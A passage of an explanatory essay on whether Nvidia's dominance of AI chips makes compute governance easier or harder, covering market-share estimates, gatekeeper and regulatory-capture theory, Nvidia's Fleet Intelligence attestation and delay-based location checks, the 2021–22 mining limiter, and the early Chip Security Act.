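# Does a single dominant AI chip vendor make compute governance easier or harder?

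## The question, the market and the two arguments

Compute governance means steering artificial intelligence by controlling or monitoring the processing power, or compute, behind it. Compute comes from AI accelerators, or AI chips, which are data-centre processors built for the huge volume of simple arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The largest projects use tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Because a chip is a physical object, a government can count it, license its export or require it to carry particular features. It can do little of this with data or algorithms, which people can copy easily.

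Nvidia, an American company, supplies the chips for most of the world's AI computing capacity, and it is not obvious whether this helps or hinders compute governance. The chokepoint argument is that having fewer vendors makes governance easier, because there are fewer chip designs to change and fewer firms to supervise. The capture argument is that a dominant vendor makes governance harder, because the vendor can block, delay or shape the rules it must follow. Both arguments can be true of the same rule.

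### What a vendor controls

The vendor of an AI chip is the company that designs it, controls its firmware, and sells it or uses it. Another firm usually manufactures it. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all use the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing power exists and who has it. Nvidia and AMD sell merchant chips, meaning chips for any buyer. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium began as custom chips (ASICs), which a large user designs or commissions for its own data centres.

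Of the vendor's powers, control over chip design is the one that nobody else can easily replace. If a chip is made without a secure place to store a cryptographic key, no later update can add one, so a government that wants this feature has to reach the vendor before the design is final.

After a chip is delivered, the vendor still controls its firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip. A chip normally accepts new firmware only if the update carries the vendor's digital signature, so neither the customer nor a regulator can change the firmware alone. Most proposals for governing chips through the hardware depend on this control. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of the chip, its firmware or its enclosure that reports on or limits how the owner uses the chip. Many such mechanisms rely on attestation, in which the chip produces a cryptographically signed statement of its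 identity and of the firmware it is running. How far that statement can be trusted depends on how well the vendor protects the signing keys.

Higher up, programmers use CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary toolkit of ready-made code for AI work. Koh reported in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (2026) that a firm that builds on CUDA ends up with a codebase tied to Nvidia, so moving to a rival is a chore even when the rival's chip is cheaper or faster. This matters to both arguments because customers will not readily leave Nvidia, either to escape a rule that applies to its chips or because Nvidia resists one.

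Demand for chips has exceeded supply, so the vendor also decides who gets them first. Nvidia has acknowledged giving priority to the customers it thinks are most likely to use the chips quickly, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025). A government that steered compute towards some users and away from others would be taking over a decision a company already makes.

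The vendor's knowledge of its customers is incomplete. In its notes on estimating sales, Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that servers packaged by Nvidia brought in only about 20% of its data-centre revenue. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assembled or sold most of the rest. This matters little for the biggest buyers. Nvidia told investors that its top five customers accounted for a little over half of data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that the figure includes purchases through middlemen. Those five are the US hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), which lead in deploying data centres. All except Meta are also major cloud companies, which rent out part of their compute. The rest of the revenue comes from many smaller buyers, including neoclouds, which are newer and smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. When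 a machine goes to one of these smaller buyers, a server maker or distributor may know more than Nvidia about where it went.

### What governments want from the vendor

Limiting who may buy chips is the demand with the longest record. Since October 2022 the United States has broadly restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls, and the vendor must check buyers and refuse forbidden sales. Refusals have not prevented diversion, the movement of controlled chips to buyers or countries not allowed to have them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all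 the compute in China.

A US executive order of October 2023 also required companies to report large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order required reports from the clusters' owners and nothing from Nvidia, but a vendor's sales records would help officials notice undeclared clusters.

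Location verification, which means checking where a chip is, depends on the vendor far more. One method is to time the chip's answer to a signal from a server whose position is known. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and in practice closer, because light moves about a third more slowly in glass fibre and every network adds delay. The timing is useless if another machine can answer in the chip's place. Ruling that out requires attestation, which depends on the vendor's firmware and keys.

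Limits on use would be the most demanding measures. Sastry and colleagues discuss several possibilities, including physical limits on how many chips can be networked together, hardware that an authority could restrict remotely, and a requirement that several parties consent before a risky training run. They offer these as illustrations and say they disagree widely among themselves about which, if any, would be desirable. All three would change the product the customer buys, so a vendor would have a commercial reason to resist them that it would not have with a reporting rule.

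### How large Nvidia's share is

Published figures for Nvidia's share run from about half to 95%. They are mostly answers to different questions.

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of the chips and over 66% of the computing capacity, so its average chip supplied about twice as much capacity as the average chip from the other four. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database measures capacity in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

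The method uses chips' specifications on paper, which can differ from their real performance. Most of the estimates are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, though Epoch AI is more confident in its numbers for Nvidia than for any other designer. The count also leaves out smaller designers, and including them would lower Nvidia's share slightly.

Google comes second. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, almost 4 million of them from its own TPUs. By those figures, TPUs made up just under a fifth of all AI compute at the end of 2025.

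Nvidia's share was not yet falling fast at that point. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of shipments in the last quarter of 2025, gives Nvidia 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5% of the total. That is close to its share of the accumulated stock. Google shipped 976,000, about 22%, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei made up the rest.

Figures from 2026 are less precise. Epoch AI revised its overview on 18 November 2026, but its data still stop at the end of 2025. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of AI computing power at about three-fifths. Koh, also on 18 November, reported industry estimates that gave Nvidia around 80% of high-end data-centre chips. In August, a Chinese business report, Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* ("Nvidia's 'moat' under siege", 2026), gave it about 90% of the accelerator market. Peddie's *AI processor sales are moving all the needles* puts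 the share of Nvidia, one of 108 makers of AI processors, as high as 95%.

Estimates of Nvidia's market share probably differ largely because they count different chips as part of the market. In Voronoi's chart of quarterly shipments, Nvidia's share is 65.5%, but it rises to 89% if Google's and Amazon's custom chips are excluded. Measuring the market by spending instead of capacity could raise the share further. Huxiu reports that a high-end Nvidia chip sells for about $30,000 and that Nvidia's profit margin is 75%, some 20 percentage points above its nearest competitor's. Google doesn't pay a margin like that on chips it designs itself.

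The right figure for Nvidia's share depends on the rule. For an export licence, the merchant market matters most, and Nvidia is almost the only seller there. If the aim is to know who could train a very large model, a TPU in Google's own data centre counts as much as a purchased GPU, and a mechanism in every Nvidia chip would miss about a third of the world's capacity. Sastry and colleagues base part of their case on Nvidia's share of over 90% in the design of data-centre GPUs, which was a fair description of GPUs but excluded Google's TPUs.

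### The chokepoint argument

Sastry and colleagues, who came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and other institutes, start from the importance of compute to the most capable models. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power, and an operation of that size is hard to hide (detectability). They add that a supplier can keep chips from a user (excludability) and that officials can measure and verify how much computing power somebody has (quantifiability).

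The last property on their list is the concentration of the supply chain. At several steps, including design and production, fewer than three suppliers hold most of the market, and supply is inelastic because entry costs are high and output grows slowly. A buyer turned away by one supplier therefore cannot easily find another, let alone start one. They rate compute high on all four properties, whereas they rate data low and algorithms medium on concentration. They conclude that concentration makes the chain easier to govern.

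There are three reasons to expect a single dominant vendor to make compute governance easier, and each can fail independently of the others. First, an engineer who adds a mechanism to one widely used chip design covers every chip of that design. Second, an inspector with only one company to watch can learn its products and its people, and can tell when something has changed. Third, a buyer with bad intentions has no other supplier to turn to.

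The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out the theory behind that last reason in a 1986 article, *Gatekeepers*. He asked when the law should place duties on a gatekeeper, a third party such as an accountant or a lawyer who can stop misconduct by declining to take part in it. He set several conditions. Ordinary penalties on the wrongdoer must be failing, and the gatekeeper must lack sufficient private reasons to act. The law must be able to make the gatekeeper detect misconduct at a reasonable cost. The gatekeeper must also be able to prevent misconduct reliably, whatever alternatives the market offers. This last condition is the one that depends on the number of vendors, because a wrongdoer who can choose among gatekeepers will look for a lax one.

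Suppose, for illustration, that each vendor has a 5% chance of being lax, independently of the others. With one vendor, a smuggler has a 5% chance of finding a lax supplier. With ten, the chance that at least one is lax is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. But if the ten are the same size, one lax vendor exposes only a tenth of the supply, while a lax monopolist exposes all of it, so the expected share exposed is 5% either way. Concentration therefore helps most against a buyer who needs few chips and is willing to shop around. It helps less against one who needs a hundred thousand and might exhaust what a small, careless vendor could deliver.

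Nvidia is also an awkward fit for the gatekeeper's role. By Huxiu's figures for price and margin, refusing to sell a high-end chip costs the company about $22,500 in profit unless another customer is waiting for it. Another customer usually is waiting during a shortage, so refusing a sale costs Nvidia little until supply catches up. Under Kraakman's theory, enforcing the duty to refuse would then require penalties large enough to outweigh the profit from a sale, and someone able to detect a breach.

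Sastry and colleagues also note that concentration could change, and governability with it. They list diversion, evasion and "decoupling" among the dangers of compute governance, and warn that the governance itself could centralise power. Decoupling could happen because restrictions give the people they bind a reason to build their own supply chain. The paper's claim also concerns the whole chain, including ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC, which manufactures for Nvidia and its rivals. A government that can act at those points may not need a dominant chip vendor.

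### The capture argument

The chokepoint argument assumes the rule exists and is about how hard it would be to carry out. Economists and political scientists have put more effort into the earlier question of where rules come from.

George Stigler's 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation* treats regulation as something that industries seek and politicians supply. An industry can offer votes and money, and in return it may get subsidies, barriers to new competitors, curbs on substitute products, and sometimes control over prices. His examples include American states' weight limits for trucks and occupational licensing. On this view, an industry wants regulation that suits it, which does not always mean less regulation. An established vendor might benefit from a costly technical requirement that it can meet and a newcomer cannot.

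Six years earlier, Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* had explained why some groups get their way more often than others. Lobbying benefits everyone with the same interest, whether or not they helped pay for it, so each member of a large group is tempted to leave it to the rest. Small groups have less of this problem, and a group in which one member has a very large stake may not have it at all, because that member will pay for the lobbying even if the others contribute nothing. Nvidia seems to be such a member among chip vendors. The people a safety rule might protect are numerous and scattered, and few of them would notice their own share of the benefit.

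Neither author was writing about how a firm's political influence and its market position affect each other. *Market Competition and Political Influence*, a 2022 article by Steven Callander, Dana Foarta and Takuo Sugaya, models that relationship. In the model, market power brings political power, which in turn protects market power. This loop is limited because when one firm gets too far ahead, its interests and the policymaker's begin to diverge. A company with no close rival has less need of a policymaker's protection and so less reason to pay for it. The model is abstract and concerns competition, not export controls or firmware, but it gives a reason to doubt that capture simply grows with market share. In the model, the divergence can also make market outcomes worse.

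Kirkwood, a fellow at the publication Tech Policy Press, applies this kind of reasoning to Nvidia directly. She calls the company a gatekeeper, but uses the word quite differently from Kraakman, to mean a firm whose position gives it economic, informational and political power. Governments want national AI infrastructure and can hardly build it without Nvidia's chips, so she asks whether they will keep investigating a company they rely on. Her main evidence is the slow progress of antitrust inquiries in several jurisdictions. She also points out that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, complained to President Trump about export controls, and that the administration later relaxed them.

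The dependence she describes is real, but its effects are harder to establish. Huang complained and the controls then loosened, which is consistent with Nvidia having influence, but also with the president already favouring sales for reasons of trade or revenue. One of her own cases suggests that states, rather than the firm, drove the outcome, since China dropped its investigation of Nvidia after trade agreements with the United States. France had confirmed that its own investigation was under way. Any influence Nvidia had was also limited. In November 2026 Koh reported that the US authorities still banned exports to China of Nvidia's most advanced chips, the Blackwell and Rubin generations, which the company would presumably be selling there if it fully controlled policy.

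The informational part of the argument deserves more attention than Kirkwood gives it, because it does not require any lobbying in the usual sense. Suppose officials ask whether a location check would slow the chips down, create a security hole, or take three years to develop. The people best placed to answer work for the vendor. If there are several vendors, officials can compare their answers, and if one company ships the feature, officials know that another was wrong to call it impossible. With a single vendor, officials need independent engineers to check its answers, and those engineers will know the product less well than the vendor's own staff.

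### A hypothetical with numbers

An invented example shows how the two arguments scale by comparing a market in which one firm has a 65% share with a market of ten equal firms. In both markets, a proposed rule would close off some sales and cost the chip industry $10 billion a year in profit, divided among firms in proportion to market share. A separate requirement to add a new hardware-enabled mechanism would cost each vendor $200 million to design, test and maintain on one chip design.

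| | One firm with 65% | Ten equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly loss from the rule, per firm | $6.5 billion | $1 billion |
| Value to that firm of cutting the rule's chances by one percentage point | $65 million | $10 million |
| Designs to change to cover at least 65% of chips | 1 | 7 |
| Fixed cost of covering them | $200 million | $1.4 billion |

To illustrate Olson's point, suppose a political campaign costs $100 million and cuts the chance of the rule by five percentage points. If we count only one year's losses, the campaign is worth $325 million to the dominant firm, which would pay for it alone. It is worth $50 million to each of the ten equal firms, so any one of them would lose money by paying for it alone. It is worth $500 million to the ten together, but they would have to agree on who contributes.

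The result depends on how much influence costs. If the same campaign cost $20 million, each of the ten firms would pay for it alone, and there would be no free-rider problem. A billion dollars a year is a large stake, and industries of ten firms do have trade associations. The dominant firm's advantage therefore lies less in hiring lobbyists, which all the firms can afford, than in efforts that are expensive or hard to share, such as a long court case or a threat to move investment elsewhere. Ten firms may also want different things. A rule that hurts most of them could help the one that already complies, making that firm an ally of the regulator.

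Having one dominant vendor saves on engineering, but perhaps less than it seems. If the industry sells 10 million chips a year and spreads the cost of the mechanism over one year's sales, the dominant firm pays about $31 per chip and each of the ten firms pays $200. On a chip that sells for $30,000, neither amount would determine whether the mechanism is affordable. The bigger advantage may be in supervision, with one team of engineers to question and one set of signing keys to audit instead of seven of each. A single vendor can still have many designs. Epoch AI's account of Nvidia's sales from 2022 to 2025 includes the A100, H100, H200, B200, B300 and three variants for the Chinese market, and a mechanism meant to cover chips already in use would have to take all of them into account.

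### Five questions to ask of each case

The hypothetical changes only the number of firms. In real cases other factors change too, and the same vendor can help with one rule and hinder another. We can separate the factors that matter by asking five questions.

1. How many designs must change? A rule that needs new silicon or firmware benefits from a market with few designs. A rule that only requires paperwork from buyers gains almost nothing.

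2. How many firms must comply? The count includes everyone whose cooperation the rule needs, so server makers, distributors and cloud companies may belong in it. Nvidia's dominance does not reduce their number.

3. Who holds the technical information? If only the vendor can say what a chip is able to do, officials are negotiating with their own source. A rival vendor, an independent laboratory or a working product on the market changes that.

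4. Who can refuse? Refusal may be open, as when a company declines to build a feature, or it may take the form of delay or an appeal to a politician. A vendor's refusal carries weight when governments have no other supplier, and a customer's when it can design its own chips.

5. What does one failure cost? A stolen signing key or a flaw in the firmware could undo a mechanism on every chip that shares it. In a market of ten equal vendors with separate systems, that might be a tenth of the chips. If the flaw ran through all of Nvidia's products, it would reach about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

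## Nvidia's firmware and its Fleet Intelligence tracking software

The engineering case for a single vendor is that a government needs to change only one firmware stack. Fleet Intelligence, a free Nvidia service, is a good test of this case. It reports the identity, condition and approximate location of the company's data-centre chips and already runs on more than 100,000 of them.

### How a chip proves what it is

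Attestation begins in the factory, where Nvidia embeds a secret cryptographic key in each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The chip signs messages with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. As long as nobody extracts the secret key, a valid signature shows that the message came from that individual chip.

When the chip is switched on, it runs a process called secure boot. Code built into the silicon checks Nvidia's signature on the first piece of firmware before running it, and each piece then checks the next. If someone has altered the firmware or Nvidia never signed it, the check fails and the chip does not load it. Secure boot does not show an outsider which signed version the chip is running, and an old version may have known flaws.

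The chip measures its firmware by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the firmware changes. When a server requests these measurements, the chip signs them together with a random number from the server, so that nobody can pass off an old response as a new one. According to Nvidia, Fleet Intelligence software on the customer's machine collects the signed measurements and sends them to an Nvidia attestation server. The server compares them with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand.

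Passing the check shows that a genuine Nvidia chip with recognised firmware responded recently, but not who is using the chip or what they are computing. The check also depends on Nvidia at every step, since Nvidia issues the certificates, signs the firmware, supplies the expected values and runs the server.

Nvidia's chips do not all support the same Fleet Intelligence features. According to Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, a set of instructions for customers, attestation works only on the Blackwell generation and newer chips. Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, can run the software without attestation. Nvidia's release notes, *Fleet Intelligence*, state that the service rejected the still older A100 until version 1.4 added support for it.

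An Nvidia official said in The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) that the gap exists because Blackwell has more security features for attestation than earlier generations. The company was looking at options for the older chips. For now, this service cannot verify the identity that an H100 reports.

### Finding a chip by timing its reply

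Knowing a chip's identity does not, by itself, help much against smuggling. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. Timing a chip's replies is one way to find out where it is.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a chip a random number and gets the signed reply 10 milliseconds later. The signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel in each direction:

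maximum distance = 200 km per ms × (10 ms ÷ 2) = 1,000 km

The chip is not in mainland China, because Hainan, the large Chinese island nearest to Singapore, is roughly 2,000 kilometres away. It could be in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, and the reply is not enough to tell which.

The 1,000-kilometre limit assumes that the signal went through fibre, but Hainan also lies outside the 1,500-kilometre limit that holds for any network.

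How useful the answer is depends on where the servers are and how long the chip takes to prepare its reply. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server in the city would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to show that a chip there is not in China. Each extra millisecond of preparation adds 100 kilometres to the radius. If signing took 20 milliseconds, the Singapore reply would arrive after 30 milliseconds, and the circle would grow to 3,000 kilometres and include southern China.

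A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, provided the chip itself signed it, because no signal can travel faster than light. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, since a busy network or an indirect route can also cause delay. The method can therefore show that a chip is outside a forbidden country, but not that it is inside one. A late or missing reply gives an inspector a reason to visit.

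In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the think tank IAPS judged that chip designers could add delay-based location checks soon and relatively cheaply, using software alone. IAPS also considered these checks harder to fake than GPS. They are much less precise than GPS, but export enforcers usually need to know only which country a chip is in.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale. Fleet Intelligence has weakened that objection, although 100,000 chips is still a small scale. The article's other objection, that a chip's location isn't enough to establish who uses or controls it, holds up better. A GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company, or it might belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

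### What Fleet Intelligence records

Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built the software, after Reuters reported on it. According to The Star, the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as precisely as other internet services can. Nvidia presented it mainly as a way for data-centre operators to monitor temperature, power use and faults. Customers would choose whether to install it. The program on their machines would be open source and could read data but not change how a chip ran, and Nvidia said that its GPUs contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. That assurance was partly for China, where the cybersecurity regulator had questioned the company about backdoors.

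The service became generally available in May 2026. Nvidia's *Get inventory report*, a technical reference page, lists what a customer can extract for each machine: the chips' serial numbers and firmware versions, the machine's public internet address, the result of the integrity check, and its city, country, latitude and longitude. The location entry has no field for the measured delay or for a margin of error, so an auditor sees a single point on the map, although the delay can only show that the machine is somewhere within a circle.

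Customers can also download a version of this report signed by Nvidia, which the company recommends for audits and regulatory compliance. According to Nvidia's *Reports*, the signature proves that Fleet Intelligence produced the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the location is correct or the list complete. A customer can limit a report to certain sites, groups of machines or dates before downloading it, so an auditor needs a separate list of serial numbers, perhaps from sales records, to notice that a machine is missing.

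The customer also decides which machines to enrol. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes an administrator installing the program on each machine and registering it with a token. The service doesn't show chips that nobody has enrolled, and smugglers have no reason to enrol theirs. The customer sets how long the service keeps the data, and the default is 365 days.

Fleet Intelligence becomes much more informative once a buyer has to enrol every machine. It stores each machine's original enrolment date and any removal date, and shows when the machine last checked in. If 500 machines in Malaysia stop checking in during the same week, someone can ask where they went.

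### From an option to a requirement

Nvidia began to make enrolment compulsory in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported on 6 November that computing providers in the region had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia cloud partners. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool, so that they could verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It also said it would keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

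This was company policy, separate from the legal mandate proposed in the Chip Security Act. Nvidia could impose it across dozens of countries because neoclouds have few other places to buy. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American Nvidia partner with a regional hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried about delays for customers who had already passed background checks, but said his company would adopt the tool if that helped them get approved for chips.

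The timing suggests that political pressure mattered too. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), Nvidia made the announcement one day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions on export controls in a closed-door interview in the House of Representatives, and three days before he was to testify in the Senate. On 16 November the Commerce Department had announced a rule on remote access to chips through data centres in third countries. Nvidia may have planned the requirement anyway, but it had left the tool optional for almost a year before the announcement.

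Having one dominant vendor probably helped here, since Congress could put pressure on most of the merchant market by summoning one person. But Nvidia chose which customers the requirement covers, and because the requirement is company policy, Nvidia can relax it without a vote or public consultation.

Coverage is small for now. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia had shipped about 10 million AI chips by the end of 2025, so 100,000 enrolled GPUs are about 1% of that total, and a smaller share once 2026 sales are included. The new requirement will raise the number, but it doesn't cover American hyperscalers (Nvidia's biggest customers), American neoclouds, or foreign companies, universities and ministries that run their own servers. It also doesn't cover chips that smugglers already have.

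Those gaps matter less if the goal is to stop chip smuggling. Amazon and Microsoft are unlikely to smuggle chips into China, and a check on foreign neoclouds is aimed closer to the likely problem. Martin reports that BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. But for a government that wants to know who could train a very large model, the exempt customers are the most important ones.

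Customers' machines send the data to a service that Nvidia hosts. Customers read the data on Nvidia's dashboard, and Nvidia signs the reports. The announcement describes customers verifying their products for BIS audits, not BIS having its own continuous view of the data. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that he had come to recognise that no company alone could stop smuggling. That claim is convenient for a company under scrutiny, but the tool's design supports it. Nvidia can require enrolment, but customers have to carry it out, and someone has to search in person for missing chips.

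### Cost and who should run the checks

The most detailed assessment of whether such a system is worth having is *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It compared methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and concluded that delay-based checks, backed by physical inspections to follow up leads, were the most robust and feasible combination. It ranked delay-based checks above inventory tools, video inspections and having owners mail chips in. Their advantage over sending inspectors everywhere was that their cost grows more slowly as the number of chips rises.

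They put the cost of deployment at "feasible but non-trivial". This is slightly less optimistic than IAPS's "relatively cheap", probably because IAPS was judging software on the chip, whereas a working enforcement system also needs servers in many places, an up-to-date record of where each chip should be, and people to investigate. CSET expected location verification to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but found significant shortcomings that it thought the policy debate had neglected.

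CSET recommends a different arrangement from Nvidia's. It wants one body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after the chip has changed hands several times. BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties could fill that role, but CSET wants a third party certified by BIS to run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia earns money from sales that the data might call into question, and a missing cluster could embarrass the company and cost it money.

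CSET would also let companies use different methods at first and have BIS decide after a trial period whether to mandate one. Nvidia's early start gives it an advantage in that trial. If BIS later asks what is practical, Nvidia will have data from a very large fleet, probably much more than an independent laboratory will have. That data could speed up a good standard, or lead to one that just matches Nvidia's product.

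### What is ready and what still needs research

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale, including some much more ambitious than establishing a chip's location and identity. A mechanism is "currently deployable" if a working prototype or production system exists, and "near-term" if it needs engineering but no fundamental research. It "requires research and development" if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and is "speculative" if there is no clear route to building it. Where earlier studies disagreed, Ansari used the more cautious rating.

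Here are the ratings of five mechanisms for monitoring how people use compute, alongside the parties whose cooperation each would mainly need.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Currently deployable | Cloud companies |
| Software that recognises AI training | Currently deployable with cooperative users; near-term against evasive ones | Cloud companies |
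| Identity checks on people who rent compute | Near-term | Cloud companies |
| Monitoring of power consumption | Currently deployable for coarse detection; near-term for identifying AI | Data-centre operators, utilities or outside observers |
| Metering of computation on the chip | Requires research and development | Chip vendors |

The four mechanisms closest to deployment depend little on who makes the chips. Cloud companies already keep billing records. Software that recognises AI training from signs such as power draw and network traffic reached 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, though nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to hide their training. A government could pursue both approaches whether Nvidia had 20% of the market or 95%.

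A single vendor would help most with on-chip metering, because it means changing the silicon or the firmware. The cheapest of the three designs Ansari describes would reuse the H100's existing performance counters, which record the number of operations, among other things. Ansari rates this design the weakest against a determined opponent, because Nvidia built the counters for debugging and software can reach them through the firmware.

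Another design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which would allow only a licensed amount of computation. Each block would have at most 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion, or 0.5%. The third design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. This processor would be easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but it would create a single point of failure. No published work has settled how much it would slow the chip.

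Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such features, plus four more years for enough of the new chips to spread. Counting from the paper's date of April 2026, that would take until some time between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari warns that the concentration of chip manufacturing, which makes hardware governance practical, may not last that long. Nvidia's share of chip design may not either, so a government that relies on one vendor for its most ambitious mechanism is assuming that the vendor will still dominate the market in the 2030s.

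### The mining limiter of 2021 and 2022

Nvidia has once before used its control of chips and firmware to restrict what owners could do with their graphics cards. In early 2021, video-game players were struggling to buy the cards, partly because of demand from people mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid for repetitive computation. Nvidia designed the GeForce RTX 3060, released on 25 February, to detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed, and offered miners a separate line of products. Later that year it put the same limit in new versions of other consumer cards, which it labelled Lite Hash Rate.

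Nvidia said the chip, its firmware and the driver, the software through which a computer controls the card, would authenticate one another so that nobody could remove the limit. Less than three weeks after the launch, Nvidia itself released a test driver that removed it from the RTX 3060 in some configurations, because code meant for internal development had been left in by mistake. The driver was genuine, so it removed the limit without breaking the authentication. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but owners who had downloaded it could keep it.

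A revised limiter lasted longer, but by August 2021 mining software could recover about 70% of full speed on the restricted cards. In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network, stole internal files and employees' credentials, and demanded that the company remove the limiter. Nvidia kept it. The group published some of the files, including two expired certificates that Nvidia had used to sign software, and criminals used these to disguise malware as Nvidia software. In May 2022 mining software reached full speed on the restricted cards, though there is no public evidence that the stolen files helped.

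Ethereum abandoned mining that September, which left the limiter without a purpose, and Nvidia dropped it from a driver released in October.

This record counts against the chokepoint argument. Nvidia designed the chip, signed the firmware and wrote the driver. It also had a commercial reason to want the limiter to work, which it might not have for a limit imposed by a regulator, and its opponents were miners and independent programmers rather than a government. Even so, Nvidia undid the first version by mistake, and the second lasted only about a year.

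Controls on today's data-centre chips should be easier to enforce than the mining limiter was. The limiter had to recognise mining on the owner's own computer, without outside monitoring. With attestation, a server that the owner does not control checks the chip's firmware. If Nvidia signed a faulty firmware version, it could remove that version from the list of accepted values, and every enrolled chip still running it would fail its next daily check. Cloud companies that expect to buy next year's chips also have a reason to protect their relationship with Nvidia, which home miners did not have.

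Those advantages are weaker against a smuggler, who has physical possession of the chips, never enrols them, and may have a state's help. Nvidia built Fleet Intelligence only to read data, so it cannot stop a chip that fails its check. Ansari argues that this kind of hardware should aim to be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves traces an inspector can find, rather than absolutely protected. The mining limiter had to prevent the forbidden use altogether, but a location check can still be useful if it fails on some chips, as long as the failures are visible.

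The damage from a stolen key would depend on which key it was. The key inside a chip identifies only that chip. Fleet Intelligence signs all customers' inventory reports with the same key, but Nvidia can replace it. According to Nvidia, customers would then download their reports again with new signatures and send them to whoever relied on the old ones. This would inconvenience auditors for perhaps a few weeks.

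Theft of the key that signs firmware would be far more serious. The thief could write firmware that every chip designed to trust the key would accept as Nvidia's. Attestation might still flag the unfamiliar version, but only if the part of the chip that measures firmware was intact. Where the signature check is fixed in silicon, Nvidia could not replace it in chips it had already sold. Given Nvidia's market share, the theft could affect most of a generation of the world's AI hardware, and regulators would depend largely on Nvidia to detect and report it.

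## The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would create a legal duty similar to Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement. The Commerce Department would have to require safeguards against diversion for advanced AI chips sent abroad, and breaking that rule would violate US export law. Most of those chips are Nvidia's, so the bill's history is a test of whether a dominant vendor can block a law that mainly affects it.

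In the first week of December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to passing. House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last lawmaker whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December. By then the bill allowed much more than it had 19 months earlier.

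### How the text changed

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. Congress on 8 May 2025. Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require that chips have a mechanism for verifying their location before they are exported. Licence holders would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with. Commerce would also study stronger measures, including ways to check what a chip was computing and to change how a smuggled chip worked, and would then have to require any it judged appropriate.

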